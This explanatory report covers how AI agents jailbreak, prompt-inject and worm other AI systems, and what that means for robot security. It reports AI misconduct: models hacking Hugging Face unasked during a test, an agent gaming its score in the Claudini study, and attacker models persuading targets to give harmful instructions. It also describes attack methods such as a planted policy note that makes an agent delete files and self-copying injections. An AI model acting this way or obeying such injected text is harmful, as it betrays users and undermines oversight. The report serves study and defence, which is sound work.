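# Can AI systems hack other AI systems, and what does that mean for the security of AI-controlled robots?

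## How can an AI system be compromised, and how does AI control a robot?

Today, the term "AI system" refers to software whose behaviour comes largely from a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that a developer has tuned on examples. Compromising such a system means making it act for someone who has no right to direct it, or stopping it from doing its job. Attackers have done this to ordinary computers for decades, and their old methods still work on the computers that run AI. Neural networks also give attackers new openings, because their behaviour depends on text, images and sound that a stranger may be able to supply. Attackers may now use AI systems themselves, and if the target controls a machine, a successful attack can cause physical movement.

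### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes the model on its own as having one input and one output, both of which a defender can filter. An AI agent, which is a model connected to tools, is harder to protect. It can run commands, browse, send messages or move a machine over many steps, and it may also keep a memory between sessions and exchange messages with other agents.

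In *Trustworthy agents in practice*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an agent as working in a loop. In each round, the model chooses a step, carries it out and uses the outcome to decide what to do next. It stops when it has finished the job or has to ask a person something. To file a travel expense claim, for example, the agent transcribes photographs of the receipts, sorts the amounts and submits them through the employer's system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly limit, the agent may ask whether it should look up the expense policy before trying again.

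The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and permissions. In the expense example, a rule in the harness might require the user's confirmation before the agent submits anything. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) also gives the harness the job of maintaining the agent's state, so that the agent can resume interrupted work. The harness is separate from the environment, which consists of the files, websites and systems the agent works with.

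This division matters because, as Anthropic points out, attackers can still exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured harness or a tool with too many permissions. A model tricked by an email can do little harm if its harness only lets it read a calendar, but it can give away a whole mailbox if the harness lets it forward messages.

### Three routes of compromise

Attacks specific to AI work through what the model reads. A jailbreak is input from a user that gets a model to do what its safety training tells it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker targets the user by hiding instructions in material the AI reads, such as a web page, file or sign, and the AI follows them as if the user had given them. For example, an email could contain instructions for an inbox assistant to forward the last ten messages to an outside address. Such attacks are possible because a language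 model typically receives its instructions, the user's request and the outside material as one stream of text. Training can teach it to give some parts more weight than others, but can't guarantee that it always will. The damage can also be delayed. Chu describes a document that corrupts an agent's long-term memory during a routine web search and changes its behaviour weeks later, in an unrelated session.

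An adversarial input is an image, sound or text altered so that a neural network misreads it or acts wrongly. The change often means nothing to a human observer, and it doesn't have to include instructions.

Attackers can also target the software and accounts a model runs on instead of the model itself. They can exploit a flaw in a login check or an error in how a program handles memory, or use a stolen password. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, treats such flaws as risks that agents share with other software. Anyone who has an agent's credentials can use its tools directly. Someone who controls the harness can rewrite the agent's standing instructions, and safety training in the model does not prevent that.

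The remaining route is the supply chain: the training data, model files, software packages and updates that developers use to build a system. An attacker may use it to plant a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI-controlled robots, describes one such attack, BALD, whose triggers included particular words and scenes. Without the trigger, the system behaved normally. Good results on ordinary tests are therefore poor evidence that a model has no backdoor, because attackers try to preserve those results.

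Real attacks can combine routes. Chu describes a malicious tool server, a program that offers an agent extra abilities, with instructions hidden in its tool descriptions. The attack arrives as a component and works as a prompt injection. Liu and colleagues classify mixed cases by the first boundary the attacker crosses, so a backdoor planted in training data counts as a supply-chain attack even if an image triggers it later. This rule is useful because it identifies the earliest point where a defence could have stopped the attack.

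### Three cases that are easy to confuse

The phrase "AI hacking AI" covers events with quite different causes. In the most familiar case, a person or group directs an AI to attack. Chu, for example, cites Anthropic's disclosure of an AI-orchestrated espionage campaign. NIST treats this as misuse and excludes it from its notice, which concerns the security of the agents themselves.

An AI may also attack other systems without being asked to while pursuing a task. In July 2026, models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to solve a test of hacking skill. Such cases fall into NIST's category of uncompromised models that still threaten the confidentiality, availability or integrity of a system, for example by following the literal wording of a task in a way its author never intended.

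A compromised AI can also pass the attack on to other AIs. For example, one agent in a company's network reads a poisoned document and sends a message to neighbouring agents, which treat it as coming from a trusted source. Chu warns that a single compromised agent can compromise a whole network of agents this way.

These cases need different remedies. Closing criminals' accounts does not stop an agent that hacks while doing an innocent task for its owner, and a filter against prompt injection does not help when nobody has injected anything. Evidence from one case also applies poorly to another. A high score on a directed hacking test shows that a model can break into a computer, but not how often it would do so unasked. A single incident can still involve more than one case, for instance if a person directs an AI to write an injection that then spreads from agent to agent.

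### The layers of a hospital robot

In an invented example, a hospital uses a wheeled robot with one arm to fetch supplies. A nurse asks it for two bags of saline from the stockroom.

The robot's sensors are cameras, a microphone, a laser scanner that measures distances, and gauges in the arm's joints. Software combines their signals into an estimate of where the robot is and what is around it. The planner, here a language model, turns the nurse's request into a sequence of steps: drive to the stockroom, find the shelf, pick up two bags, and return. At the shelf, a vision-language-action model takes over. This neural network takes camera images and an instruction ("pick up the bag on the left") and outputs robot movements, often in short batches. The motor controller, usually a conventional program with no AI in it, converts those movements into electrical commands to the motors and corrects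 them many times a second.

An independent safety stop operates alongside these systems. It might cut power to the motors when somebody presses a red button or when a protective scanner detects a person too close to the arm. It is independent only if neither the planner nor the vision-language-action model can overrule it or switch it off.

Other layers connect the parts. Many robots use ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), which despite its name is mainly a messaging system. One program publishes camera images or movement commands on a named channel, and other programs subscribe to it. Firmware is the low-level software inside devices such as the motor drives and the battery. Wireless links connect the robot to the hospital's network and perhaps to a technician's tablet. A cloud service may store maps, deliver updates and even run the planner remotely. One service often supports a whole fleet,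 meaning many robots of the same make that share it, along with software and often credentials.

Liu and colleagues write the path from request to movement as a chain:

$$\text{inputs} \to \text{world estimate} \to \text{reasoning} \to \text{plan} \to \text{action} \to \text{robot} \to \text{room}$$

The inputs are the nurse's request, the robot's memory and any documents it has retrieved, and the current raw sensor data. Each action changes the state of the robot and then the room, and the sensors measure those changes at the next step. Because of this loop, errors can compound. If the arm moves slightly wrong, the wrist camera records the shelf from a slightly wrong angle, and the next movement starts from there.

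The three routes do not reach every layer equally.

| Layer | Through what the AI reads or senses | Through software and accounts | Through the supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Altered objects, light or sound | Forged sensor data | Tampered image-recognition model |
| Planner | Jailbreaks; injections in signs, files or memory | Rewritten instructions, stolen account | Poisoned training data or weights |
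| Vision-language-action model | Adversarial images or wording | Forged camera images, swapped model file | Backdoor in data or weights |
| Motor controller | Only through commands from the layers above | Forged movement commands | Tampered control software |
| Independent safety stop | No instructions reach it, though a blocked scanner may trigger it | Only if its settings are open to the network | Faulty or tampered parts |
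| ROS 2 messaging | Carries the effects onward | Forged messages, stolen keys | Malicious package |
| Firmware | No direct path | Flaws in the device or its update process | Malicious update |
| Wireless links | No direct path | Interception, weak pairing | Flawed radio component |
| Cloud service | Injections, if it runs the planner | Stolen credentials, flawed interfaces | Bad model or update sent to the fleet |

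An attacker who can reach only the top rows of the table may still be able to move the arm. Liu and colleagues argue that, for robots in general, corrupting information the model trusts can be enough, without breaking into the motors. Suppose somebody tapes a notice to the stockroom door saying that all saline now goes to the loading dock. The robot reads the notice correctly, but its planner wrongly treats it as an order, so a better camera would not help. A printed pattern that makes the vision-language-action model misjudge the bag's position is a different problem, which requires perception that withstands tampering.

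Many robots have only some of these layers. A factory arm that repeats a fixed program has no planner into which an attacker could inject instructions. In some newer designs, a single vision-language-action model handles nearly every step from image to movement and produces no written plan that a separate program could check. Other robots work without a cloud connection. An attack demonstrated on one robot is therefore evidence about another robot's risk only if the second has the layers the attack relied on.

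Research has also covered the layers unevenly. Of the 58 attack records that Liu and colleagues collected up to August 2026, 29 involved perception and sensors and 29 involved the interface where a model's output becomes an action. Only six attack records and two of the 61 defence records involved messaging software, networks or cloud services. Liu and colleagues caution that such counts measure academic attention and not danger, so a hospital can't infer from the small number of records on cloud services that those services are safe.

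### How to read an attack success rate

Much of the evidence about these attacks comes as an attack success rate, and the phrase covers several different quantities. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, object to the name itself. It suggests the share of attacks that succeed, whereas studies of jailbreaks usually report the share of *goals* met. A test set might hold 100 forbidden requests, and a request counts as a success if any of the permitted attempts works. The number of permitted attempts then matters enormously. If each attempt has the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

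$$1-(1-p)^K$$

A jailbreak with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 attempts, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, and a 98% chance in 392. The actual odds will differ when attackers learn from their failures, and some requests are harder than others, but more attempts still raise the chance of success.

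One group of researchers reported that their jailbreak succeeded on 89% of test items, against 31% for an established rival. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the new method had 392 attempts at each item, compared with one for the rival. They also tried a crude alternative on Llama 2 7B, a small open model. They sent each request unchanged 50 times, with the randomness of the answers turned up, and got at least one answer that counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best specialised jailbreak in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

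A success rate per attempt looks far smaller than a best-of-many rate, but the model may be no safer. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI agent can be compromised, you'd never know*, reports a prompt-injection competition run by the security company Gray Swan, which calculated rates over all of the more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models. If the attempts had been split equally, each model would have received about 21,000, and a 1% rate would have meant about 210 successful injections. The best-of-many rate is the better measure of the risk from an attacker who can retry all night without being noticed, while a notice that the hospital robot passes once is closer to a single attempt.

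The choice of attack settings can also inflate a headline success rate, even when the reported figure is correct. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 36 variants of one jailbreak on the model Mistral-7B. The best variant succeeded on 81% of test items, about five times the typical result, and for every item at least one variant succeeded.

A person or program must also decide whether an attack succeeded, and the measured success rate depends on the criteria. Nguyen and colleagues tested jailbreaks that translate a request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Across 150 pairings of a request with a model, the attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success. A stricter judge, which also scored how specific and convincing each answer was, put the rate at 2.7%. Part of the gap arose because some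 answers only translated the request back into English, as 31 of 50 reviewed answers from one model did.

An attack on a robot can also change its plan without changing what it physically does. Liu and colleagues recommend measuring the success rate for each separately, as a share of all test tasks. Suppose an attacker tries in 100 tests to make the hospital robot deliver saline to the wrong ward. The planner might adopt the false destination in 60 tests, but the robot might complete the delivery in only 15 of them. In the other 45, a shut door, a collision check or a dropped bag might prevent it. The attack success rate would then be 60% for the planner and 15% for the physical delivery. A study that recorded only whether the language model refused would miss this difference and, as Liu and colleagues warn, systematically overestimate the physical risk.

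## Can one AI model talk another out of its safety rules?

One language model can often get another to break its safety rules by writing to it in ordinary language, with no more access than any customer has. But some models resist far better than others, and the best-known figure in this field, a success rate of 97.14%, does not mean that any one attack works 97% of the time.

### The basic loop

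*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced an automated jailbreak called PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). Until then, people mostly wrote jailbreaks by hand or ran a computer search for strings of gibberish, and the search could take hundreds of thousands of queries. PAIR uses one model as the attacker, another as the target and a third as the judge. The researchers tell the attacker what forbidden content to obtain and suggest an approach, such as a logical argument, an appeal to authority or role-play. The attacker writes a prompt, the target answers, and the judge decides whether the answer counts as a jailbreak. If it doesn't, the attacker receives the prompt, the answer and the verdict, and tries again. Each prompt starts a new conversation, so the target has no record of earlier attempts.

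For each of 100 forbidden requests, the researchers ran 30 of these loops in parallel, with up to three attempts in each, for a maximum of 90 attempts. PAIR succeeded on 88% of the requests against Vicuna, a small open model, 73% against Google's Gemini Pro and 48% against GPT-4, but only 4% against Llama 2 and none against Claude 2.1. On average, a success against Vicuna took 34 seconds and cost less than three cents. In a comparison with human annotators, the judge missed 47% of real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 7% of the other answers, so the true success rates may have been higher.

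Those models are long out of date, but testers still run PAIR against new ones, and researchers have adapted it to robots as RoboPAIR.

### Four reasoning models against nine targets

In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) dropped most of this machinery. Their attackers were four reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B), which work through a problem in a scratchpad before answering and can therefore plan an approach without the target seeing it. Each attacker received instructions containing one harmful request, then chatted with a target for ten turns, starting with "Hi!". Here the target could see the whole conversation, so an attacker could begin with something harmless and escalate gradually.

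The nine targets included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-V3. The 70 requests covered subjects such as cybercrime, poison and explosives. Every attacker tried every request on every target, for a total of 4 × 9 × 70 × 10 = 25,200 messages. Three judge models scored each reply from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for instructions detailed enough for a layperson to follow. The researchers scored 100 replies themselves, and their scores closely matched the judges'. They could not check whether all the instructions would work, so a top score means only that a reply looked usable.

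The conversations ran without human intervention, but the method as a whole was not autonomous, because the researchers had refined the attackers' instructions through extensive pretesting. Those instructions explained how to handle refusals and suggested persuasive strategies. The attackers did not appear able to succeed when given only a brief order to jailbreak the target. In the main experiment, they mostly kept to the suggested strategies. They used flattery or other ways of building rapport in 84.75% of cases, and an educational or research framing in 68.56%.

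The attackers' success rates also varied. DeepSeek-R1 got a top score from at least one target on 90% of the requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87.14%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71.43% and Qwen3 on 12.86%. Qwen3 tended to explain its strategy to the target, and sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent a jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 often stopped once it had succeeded, sometimes citing ethical constraints, while Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail.

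### What the 97.14% counts

The overall success rate is a share of test items. For 68 of the 70 requests, at least one attacker got a top-scoring reply out of at least one target. Each request had 36 pairings of attacker and target, and one success among them was enough. If every pairing had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one would be

$$1-(1-0.1)^{36} \approx 0.977$$

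or about 98%, slightly more than the study's figure. Real pairings are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed, but the calculation shows that a very high overall rate is compatible with a low rate for a typical pairing. Counted by single replies, top scores were uncommon. They made up 7.89% of the replies on cybercrime, the worst category, and 2.31% of those on drugs, the best.

The results for each target are more useful for choosing a model than the headline figure. At least one of the four attackers got a top score against DeepSeek-V3 on 63 of the requests (90%), against Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71.43%, against GPT-4o on 61.43%, against Llama 3.1 70B on 32.86% and against Claude 4 Sonnet on two (2.86%). The headline figure would still have been 90% if the researchers had tested only DeepSeek-V3.

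Hagendorff and colleagues ran two control experiments to find out what caused the harmful replies. In one, they put each request directly to the targets. Average scores were at most 0.557 out of 5, and even DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring reply to only 4.28% of the requests. Comparing that percentage with the results under attack somewhat exaggerates the effect of persuasion, because a target under attack had 40 chances to give such a reply to each request (four attackers, ten turns each). Repetition alone can make a large difference, as Chouldechova and colleagues found when they sent Llama 2 the same requests 50 times. But the conversations did have an effect, because the average score per reply, which extra chances don't inflate, was also much higher under attack, at 1.845 with DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker and 2.192 with Grok 3 Mini.

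In the other control, DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, played the attacker with the same instructions and a random subset of the requests. Only four of 900 replies got the top score. The researchers conclude that advanced reasoning is essential for a high success rate, but they tested only one attacker without reasoning, which is too few to show that reasoning is necessary. Reasoning probably helps, but it's clearly not sufficient, since Qwen3 235B, which does reason, had an average score of 0.55, lower than DeepSeek-V3's 0.885.

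They also tested a defence, attaching a short, fixed note to every message the target received. The note told the target to refuse firmly if anything earlier in the conversation had asked for harm or escalated towards it. With DeepSeek-R1 attacking on ten of the requests, only five of 900 messages drew a top score, and the average fell to 0.855 from 1.844 in the main experiment. The researchers did not measure how often the note would make a model refuse harmless users, such as a nurse asking which dose of a drug is dangerous.

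### Agents that write the attack program

In the experiments so far, the attacking model wrote the messages itself. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents instead wrote the programs that generate attacks. This is an example of autoresearch, a loop in which an AI agent proposes, runs and revises experiments without a person at each step.

The programs attach a short string of tokens, the pieces into which a model divides text, to a request. The string need not make sense to a human. A program searches for the string $x$ that makes the model most likely to answer the request $r$ with a chosen text $t_1,\dots,t_T$, which means minimising

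$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p(t_i \mid r, x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives to each successive token of the chosen text. A loss near zero means the model is almost certain to produce that text. To decide which tokens to change, the search uses the model's gradients, which measure how the loss responds to small changes in the input. Calculating gradients requires the model's weights, so an attacker can run the search directly on an open or stolen model, but not on one that a company keeps behind its own interface.

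The main agent, Claude Opus 4.6, started with 33 existing search methods and their scores. It read the earlier results, wrote a new variant, ran it on a computing cluster and used the score to plan the next. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. An attacker would have to get past such a filter to reach the model it protects. The agent developed its variants on one harmful request, with a limit of $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations. The researchers then tried them on 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with a limit of $3 \times 10^{17}$ operations for each attack.

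The best existing method got 19 of the 40 requests (47.5%) past the filter. Two separate runs of the agent produced methods that got 30 (75%) and 32 (80%) past it. Each of these two methods was the best of about 100 variants tested on the same 40 requests, which inflates its score. But the gap between 19 and 32 is wide, and the two runs produced quite different algorithms.

Some of the agent's methods also worked on a model it hadn't used to develop them. It had developed them on three small open models, where the task was to force the model to output random sequences of tokens. When the researchers used the best method for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist such attacks, it forced the chosen output in all 50 test cases. The best earlier method, after automatic tuning, succeeded in 82%. The algorithm still had to run on the new model, with access to its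 weights, to find strings that worked there, so the result doesn't suggest that one string would work on every model.

The agents mostly recombined and tuned published methods, and did much worse without the library to start from. Late in one run, Claude began gaming the score instead of improving the attack. Even so, the agents' attacks beat every earlier method in the comparison, and Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, did about as well as Claude.

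Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AUTORISE*, ran a similar loop without access to any model's weights. Their agent rewrote a program that composes jailbreak prompts, sent the prompts to commercial models and used the verdicts of three judge models to revise the program. Two runs together cost $116 and took about 15 hours. Each produced a set of 200 prompts, chosen from those that had already worked. On five models the agent had not practiced on, 40.0% of the prompts in the better set succeeded, compared with 23.0% for the strongest existing set.

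The success rates behind that average vary about as widely as those for Hagendorff's targets. The same 200 prompts worked 88% of the time on GPT-4.1-mini and 3% of the time on GPT-5.2. Late in the run, the agent's attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded in 46% of attempts when it could change only numerical settings, and in 79% when it could rewrite the whole program. Testing a defence against a fixed list of known jailbreaks therefore overstates how well it would work against an agent that can change its methods.

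### Do abler models erode the safeguards of others?

Hagendorff and colleagues see a larger danger, which they call alignment regression. As models become better at reasoning and strategy, they also become better at undermining the safety training of other models. Each new generation may therefore leave models as a whole less safe, but only if attackers improve faster than their targets.

Their experiment did not test that. The four attackers came from four companies and differed in many ways besides ability, and one of the two most successful was a "Mini" model. A proper test would use successive models from one family to attack the same targets.

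Several results suggest, however, that newer target models are harder to talk out of their rules. OpenAI's o4-mini gave way on 34.29% of Hagendorff's requests, compared with 61.43% for the company's older GPT-4o. Gautam and colleagues had their agent develop one set of prompts against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. The prompts worked 12.2% of the time on GPT-5.4 but 42.0% of the time on the older GPT-4.1, which the agent had not practised on in that run. OpenAI also tests its models with jailbreaks that adapt over several turns. 鲍 reports in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news article on OpenAI's system card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), that both models resisted these jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, however many attempts the attacker had.

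Progress isn't steady, however. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests each. One method was a tree search, in which an attacking model develops several lines of prompts and drops the weak ones. Another was a single persuasive rewording with no feedback. A run counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models rated the reply harmful.

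| Share of attack runs that succeeded | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, all runs | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Tree search, only where the model replied | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasive rewording, all runs | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Persuasive rewording, only where the model replied | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Across both methods, the attack success rate fell from 5.76% for Opus 4.8 to 2.72% for Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% for Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. Much of Fable 5's advantage against tree search came from returning empty responses to many prompts. Its resistance to persuasion was genuine, but Fable 5.1 did not retain it.

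Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the others, so a better attacker might explain some of the rise, which bears directly on alignment regression. Franco doubts that the attacker explains the whole rise, since a stronger one should have raised both methods' success rates by similar amounts. Franco has not run the newer attacker against Fable 5, which would settle the question.

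Franco also ran PAIR, which succeeded in 7.66% of runs against Opus 4.8, so an old method can still work when a newer model runs it. Fixed disguises such as encodings and ciphers succeeded in at most 0.17% of attempts. In 2023, PAIR failed on all 100 requests against Claude 2.1, but the attackers, requests and judges were different then, so the higher rate isn't evidence that Claude models have become weaker.

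Alignment regression therefore has little support as a forecast about the newest models, but it is more convincing as a warning about old ones. If nobody updates a robot's planner, it stays only as resistant to attack as it was when installed, while attackers can switch to newer models.

### Classifiers around the model

Franco's test did not include classifiers, the separate AI systems that companies place around their models to check what goes in or comes out and that can block the exchange. Hagendorff and colleagues thought that filtering outputs with additional judge models would be too slow and expensive, but the leading companies now run classifiers on their products. Anthropic relies heavily on such safeguards, and it launched Fable 5 with classifiers that detect and block dangerous uses in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products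 as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

Classifiers can be very effective against a known attack. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, after one jailbreak technique had prompted US export controls, Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. New techniques may succeed more often. People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers a hacker's claim to have jailbroken the model shortly after its launch, which Anthropic said was not a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

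Classifiers can also hide a weakness in the model behind them. In late October 2026, testers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received early versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test in which an early version, with its classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. Versions with the full safeguards refused throughout, so an ordinary user would not have seen the weakness. OpenAI then supplied an updated model that refused every request even without classifiers. The test used plain requests, not jailbreaks, but the results show why testers need to examine each layer separately.

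A second layer helps less if it fails in the same cases as the first. Suppose a reworded request gets past the model's training 8% of the time and past a classifier 1% of the time. If these failures are independent, the request gets past both only 0.08% of the time, though an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts still has about a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, wording that makes a harmful request look innocent to the model may well do the same to the classifier. But a company that sees hundreds of blocked attempts can close the account. A classifier is also a neural network, and publishing its weights lets attackers practise on it in private, as the attacks in *Claudini* illustrate.

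Stricter classifiers also block more harmless questions. If one biology question in 10,000 is malicious and a classifier stops 1% of the harmless ones, it will block about 100 harmless questions for every malicious one it receives. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce such false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons.

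## Can one AI agent hijack another through what it reads?

An AI agent can take control of another by placing instructions where the other will read them. How often this works depends heavily on the target's model. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), teams of agents wrote such instructions, called prompt injections. The teams eventually succeeded on 99 of 100 tasks against each of three open models, but on only 34 against Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Researchers have also got such instructions to spread from agent to agent in isolated test systems.

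### Why a model follows instructions in a file

Prompt injection works because a model receives its instructions and outside material as one stream of text. The harness usually marks where each part came from, but these markers are only more input, and the model has learned from examples to put the user's instructions first.

In older software, a programmer can send a database the command and the data separately, and the database will never run the data as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. It also can't ignore every instruction in outside material, because users often want an agent to follow the set-up steps in a file or the directions in an email. Chu, who surveyed 116 papers, traces every attack on agents' use of tools to a single cause, "principal trust inversion", in which outside material gets the trust that belongs to the user.

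*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) includes a successful injection that looked like an office rule. Suppose a user asks an agent to move a meeting, and the details are in a shared file where an attacker has added a note. According to the note, company policy requires staff to log each rescheduled meeting by deleting a certain tracking file. The agent opens the shared file to find the new time, and the harness adds the whole text to the model's input. Because the rule is plausible and relates to the user's request, the model treats the deletion as part of the job. It outputs one command to change the calendar and another to delete the tracking file. The harness confirms that the agent has permission to delete files and runs both commands.

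The attacker only needed to be able to edit a file, without a password or a software flaw. The same kind of attack can work on an agent that steers a robot or one that reads logs to look for intruders.

### Agents that look for weaknesses

In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search for such attacks. Like *Claudini*, the system uses autoresearch, but it saves explanations of why attacks worked along with the attacks. If an old attack fails after an update, a tester with only the attack can't tell whether the developer has fixed the weakness or the wording no longer suits the target. A tester who also has the explanation can check whether it still holds.

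A lead agent picks a test case. A second agent writes a hypothesis stating why the target might fail there, what condition would make the failure possible, and what observation would refute it. A third agent writes the attack only after the hypothesis is set, so the system can't invent an explanation after a lucky success. The system runs the attack on the target in a fresh sandbox (an isolated computing environment), and a judge decides whether the target did something harmful. A fourth agent checks the hypothesis against the target's actions and labels it confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. Every ten rounds, a fifth agent audits the collection for gaps, weak hypotheses and attacks that only fooled the judge.

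A weakness enters the final list after at least three confirmations, including at least one successful attack. With $c$ confirmations in $n$ conclusive tests, it must also satisfy

$$\frac{c+1}{n+2} \ge 0.6$$

A hypothesis about a weakness qualifies if three of four tests confirm it (a score of 0.67), but not if three of five do (0.57). One that qualified was that a target agent would accept a claim of ownership in place of proper credentials. It applied only if nothing else checked whether the action was authorised, and it would have failed if the target had verified the owner. Eight tests confirmed it and none refuted it.

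The targets were Claude Code and Codex, coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI that can edit files and run commands. Mao and colleagues ran each with three Chinese models in place of Anthropic's and OpenAI's own: MiniMax-M2.7, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The attackers were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The three target models were not the strongest available, and the study does not measure how easily an agent could hijack Claude or GPT.

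With three sets of tests, this made 18 combinations of agent, model and test set. The system found 117 weaknesses, which fall into eight families:

- false claims of authorisation
- harm split across several steps
- a harmless-sounding purpose
- forged signs of trustworthiness
- a pretext that makes the action look routine
- manipulation of outcomes
- fictional framing
- replacement of the agent's goal

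False claims of authorisation were the largest family of weaknesses, with 29, and appeared in 15 of the 18 combinations. Split harm, in which a harmful action is divided into smaller steps, came next with 23. In one example, six routine edits to a configuration file together removed a security scan from a software project. Fictional framing, which is common in chatbot jailbreaks, appeared in only two combinations.

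The researchers then tested the weaknesses on cases that were new to the system, with one attack per case and no retries. On average, 47.0% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 32.8% for the best rival method, an adaptation of Gautam and colleagues' AUTORISE. The comparison favors the new system because most of the rivals used a different attacking model, Qwen-3.7-Max. When Mao and colleagues ran their system with Qwen against DeepSeek in Claude Code, it tied with the best rival on one test set and led by one point on another and about 11 on the third. That rerun did not include AUTORISE. The attacks published with the three test sets also did better than any rival, succeeding about 37% of the time on average without any search. The new system's gain over these publicly available attacks was therefore about ten points.

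The explanations do seem to help, though. When the researchers removed the requirement to state what would refute a hypothesis, the success rate fell by 13 points on average. The weaknesses also carried over between models. In one set of tests, weaknesses found on one model worked on a second model 88% as often as those found on the second model itself. So switching to a different model may protect an owner less than it seems.

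### Direct attacks, injections and repairs

The 47.0% average combines two kinds of attack. In the AgentHazard tests, the attacker is the user and can send several messages, which makes these attacks closer to jailbreaks. They succeeded in 77.4% of cases in Claude Code and 74.8% in Codex. In the AgentDyn tests, the attacker can only alter material that the agent encounters while shopping, working with code or doing everyday tasks for someone else. These injections succeeded in 25.0% of cases in Claude Code and 20.2% in Codex. Success rates for individual models ranged from 9% for Kimi to 41% for DeepSeek, both in Codex.

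An attacker who chats with an agent can respond to its objections, while an injection has to work as written and compete with the task the user set. The two test sets also have different tasks and judges, so the gap of about 50 points does not measure the effect of the route alone. In the third set, DTap, which includes both routes, weaknesses from AgentHazard worked in 49.6% of direct attacks and 28.1% of injections. Those from AgentDyn worked about equally well in both, at 42.6% of direct attacks and 41.8% of injections. An attacker who develops an attack for injection may therefore lose little by injecting it rather than sending it directly.

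Mao and colleagues also used the explanations to repair the agents. For each family of weaknesses in AgentHazard, they wrote a patch for the condition that made the attacks possible. One patch checked authorisation before a privileged action, and another checked the combined effect of several steps. Together, the patches cut the attack success rate on unseen cases by 41 percentage points, to 36.7% in Claude Code and 33.3% in Codex. That was about 14 points lower than with Llama Guard, a general-purpose filter model. The test covered only direct attacks, so the patches' effect on injections is unknown. The attacks were also not changed to get around the patches, and an attacker who knew about the patches might do better.

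### Instructions that copy themselves

If an injection also tells the agent to pass it on, it can become a worm, a program or text that spreads by copying itself. Morris II (2024) spread this way between AI email assistants. An assistant that retrieved an email containing the injection copied the instructions into messages it sent. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, point out that the experiment used simplified assistants and that the infection ended once an assistant stopped retrieving the email. *Prompt Infection*, published later in 2024, extended the idea to groups of cooperating agents.

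Worms can spread more easily among newer agents, because these agents keep files between sessions and talk to one another in shared channels. Zhang and colleagues tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent with more than 40,000 active installations. OpenClaw starts every session by loading files of standing instructions, which it can edit. In the attack, an infected agent persuades a newcomer to add instructions disguised as set-up steps to one of these files. The newcomer then runs the attacker's command at the start of every session and passes the steps on to other agents it meets.

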